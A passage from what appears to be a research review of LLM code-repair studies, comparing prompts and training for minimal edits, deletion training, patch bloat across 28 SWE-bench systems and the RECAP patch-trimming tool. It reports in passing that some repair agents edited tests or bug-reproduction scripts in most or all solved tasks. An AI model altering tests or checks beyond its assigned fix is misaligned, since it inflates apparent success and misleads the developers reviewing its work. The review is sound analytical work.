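| Qwen3 14B | 14.9% | 14.5% | 0.105 | 0.074 |

The flat pass rates again suggest a changed habit. But both models solve so few of these bugs that the result is weak evidence about whether they could fix the harder ones with small edits.

### Training and prompting the same model

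*QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a prompt with training on the same model and task, which Zhu and colleagues did not do. It used two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. The prompt added a request to make minimal changes to the buggy code. One form of reinforcement learning rewarded only passing the tests, and another gave slightly less reward for larger edits. In the main Python run, this penalty applied only when at least 80% of the attempts at a program passed, and it reduced the reward by at most 5%.

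The tests covered 164 Python functions with hand-made bugs and 352 programs in Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Ke and colleagues counted how many repairs passed and how many of those also changed no more lines than the reference fix. These are the results for the model with 7 billion parameters:

| Method | Python, passed | Python, passed with a minimal edit | Verilog, passed | Verilog, passed with a minimal edit |
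|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Minimal-edit prompt | 87.2% | 66.5% | 57.1% | 38.0% |
| Training for correctness | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Training for correctness and small edits | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

In Python, the prompt raised the share of minimal repairs by 6 percentage points and training raised it by 21, although the overall pass rate rose by only 5 points. A weak response to an instruction is therefore poor evidence that a model can't make small edits. However, the experiment tried only one mildly worded prompt, and stricter wording might have narrowed the gap, as it did for Qwen3-14B.

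Prompting did not raise the share of minimal Python repairs for the model with 3 billion parameters, which was 33.7% without the prompt and 32.1% with it. Training raised the share to 68.0%. But training also raised the model's pass rate from 53.8% to 79.1%, so the model got better at repairing code, and we can't tell how much of the increase in minimal repairs came from a habit of making smaller edits.

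In Python, the prompt had a stronger effect on two larger models, both now outdated. The share of minimal repairs rose from 44.9% to 63.8% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 52.2% to 62.6% for GPT-4. But in Verilog, GPT-4's pass rate fell from 69.5% to 56.0%.

Training for correctness alone may be one cause of over-editing. In Verilog, it raised the pass rate by 11 points but reduced the share of minimal repairs from 36.7% to 8.5%. When tests are the only source of reward, a model isn't penalized for rewriting code that already works. Frontier models may over-edit partly for this reason, but the experiment covers only two small models. It would also help to give the minimal-edit prompt to the model trained only for correctness. If its edits shrank again, the training would have changed how it edits by default without removing its ability to make small edits.

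### Adding deletion examples

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested in a pilot experiment whether training could reduce deletion avoidance. They trained an in-house model with 7 billion parameters on 15.9 billion tokens of code, and then trained a second copy on the same data plus 12,821 deletion examples. These examples made up about 0.7% of the tokens, and none came from the CanItDelete test tasks.

| Result | Without deletion examples | With deletion examples |
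|---|---|---|
| CanItDelete, success | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| CanItDelete, incomplete deletion | 80.4% | 66.5% |
| CanItDelete, over-deletion | 10.6% | 16.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 30.7% |
| CanItEdit | 44.3% | 45.7% |
| EDIT-Bench | 39.3% | 39.1% |

After the added training, the model removed all the required code in 33.5% of tasks, up from 19.6%. About half of that gain went into edits that also damaged something else, and over-deletion grew by 6.2 percentage points. Over-deletion grew because the model finished many more deletions while becoming only slightly better at stopping in the right place. The share of edits that removed all the required code but were invalid fell from 67% to 59%.

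Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that models are undertrained at deletion rather than incapable of it. That may be true, but a model that lacks an ability until it is trained still has a capability limit. Stronger models wrote the answers in the training examples, so the trained model may have learned new skills from them. Even after training, it failed 86% of the CanItDelete tasks, though the benchmark consists of unusually hard deletions.

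The gain of 5.3 points on SWE-bench Verified is harder to attribute to deletion. The researchers point out that most tasks in that benchmark require deleting something. But 2,821 of the added examples were also repairs that another model had made as a coding agent, working across several files. SWE-bench Verified requires the same kind of work, so this practice could have raised the score regardless of what the examples deleted. A fairer baseline would include an equal number of agent repairs that mostly add or replace code.

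The pilot also covers only one model, trained once with the examples and once without. The scores are averages of three test runs, with no figures for how much the runs varied. Even those figures wouldn't show how much the results would change if the researchers repeated the training.

### Patch size in 28 repair systems

Developers who use a commercial model usually can't retrain it, but they can trim its patches afterwards. Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) built a tool for this, RECAP, in *Refine After Generation*. They first looked at the tasks solved by each of 28 repair systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, and compared the systems' patches with those written by the projects' developers.

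The median system changed 122% more lines than the developers, touched 13% more files and added 44% more cyclomatic complexity. All 28 systems changed more lines on average, although three had less net growth than the developers. These figures average the ratios for each task, so tasks with tiny developer patches affect them heavily. If a developer changes two lines and a system changes 20, that task counts as +900%.

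Extra tests explain some of the most extreme averages. A system from Zai changed 15,143% more lines than the developers on average, and it had edited tests or scripts for reproducing bugs in 320 of its 341 solved tasks. But the median system did this in only seven tasks, and two systems that never did it, Trae and Lingxi, still changed 98% and 82% more lines. Goel and colleagues found that agents' and developers' edits were nearly equal in size outside test files. The results may differ because the agents or the methods of averaging were different.

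Luo and colleagues then grouped the systems by design:

| Group | Average extra lines changed |
|---|---|
| Revises its patch repeatedly | +406% |
| Does not revise repeatedly | +96% |
| The 12 systems that solved the most tasks | +223% |
| The 12 systems that solved the fewest | +118% |
| Explicit instruction to keep patches small | +209% |
| Implicit guidance toward small patches | +50% |
| No such instruction | +191% |

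They conclude that large patches come from features that make systems more capable, such as repeated revision, and that surface controls like output format and prompt wording have little effect. Systems with explicit instructions produced patches at least as large as systems without them. Systems that selected context by the structure of the code made smaller changes than those that read fixed windows of text (+73% compared with +300%).

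Luo and colleagues treat these comparisons between systems as associations, not causes. Developers may have added an explicit instruction because their system's patches were already too large. The systems also use different models, which can make a large difference. Across five models, SWE-agent's average ranges from +276% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to +4,462% with a smaller model trained for the framework, although the smaller model also edited tests or scripts in every task it solved.

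The study did not run the same repair system with and without a plain request for a concise patch, so it can't show that such requests don't work. The experiment in which Zhu and colleagues gave the same models both prompts is stronger evidence on that question.

### Trimming a finished patch

RECAP uses a separate model, Qwen3.5-27B, which receives the bug report, the relevant code and the finished patch, and writes a shorter patch. Luo and colleagues trained it mainly on developers' patches that another model had deliberately inflated. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same trimming task with a prompt alone. Each system below had attempted all 500 tasks:

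| Repair system | Solved, original | Solved, Claude prompt | Solved, RECAP | Extra lines, original | Extra lines, Claude prompt | Extra lines, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 254 | 215 | 258 | +18% | +1% | −10% |
| SWE-agent | 333 | 303 | 357 | +691% | +42% | +25% |
| Moatless | 354 | 310 | 350 | +133% | +22% | +5% |
| OpenHands | 359 | 330 | 363 | +127% | +8% | −3% |

Both methods removed most of the extra lines, so the tests did not require most of them. But the prompted model lost 29 to 44 solved tasks per system, while RECAP lost four on Moatless and gained tasks on the other three. (The paper's abstract says that the alternatives, including prompting, lost 49 to 217, but that range leaves out the prompt's smaller losses.)

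Across the four systems, RECAP repaired 121 patches that had failed but broke 93 that had worked, which its totals don't show. Luo and colleagues take the repaired patches as evidence that unneeded edits had been causing failures. That is possible, but RECAP also saw the bug report and the code, so it effectively had a second attempt at the task. Its underlying model may also have seen some of the developers' patches in training. Comparing RECAP with an ordinary second attempt by the same model would help separate these explanations.

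A safer version of RECAP keeps the original patch whenever the trimmed one fails the tests. It raised the totals to between 280 and 382 solved tasks and lost none that were already solved, which suggests that it used the same tests that determine the score. Developers don't have those tests when they fix a new bug.

The study also compares prompting with training on the same model. Without RECAP's training, Qwen3.5-27B trimmed the patches to an average of 37% more lines than the developers', but the average number of solved tasks fell from 325 to 293. After supervised fine-tuning, the patches had 15% more lines than the developers', but only 276 tasks remained solved. Adding preference optimization reduced the excess to 4% and raised the number of solved tasks to 332.

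Supervised fine-tuning thus made edits smaller but less correct here, as it did for Zhu and colleagues. Luo and colleagues say that the second stage taught the model restraint. This explanation is incomplete, because the model learned to avoid patches larger than the developer's, not patches that had cut too much.

An untrained model can evidently shorten a patch on request, but it often removes something the patch needs. As in CanItDelete, asking a model to remove code doesn't give it the skill to judge what is safe to remove. Training improved that skill, but RECAP still broke about 7% of the working patches. Its patches also averaged 40% less net growth than the developers' own, so it may have removed useful code that the tests don't cover, such as handling for unusual inputs.
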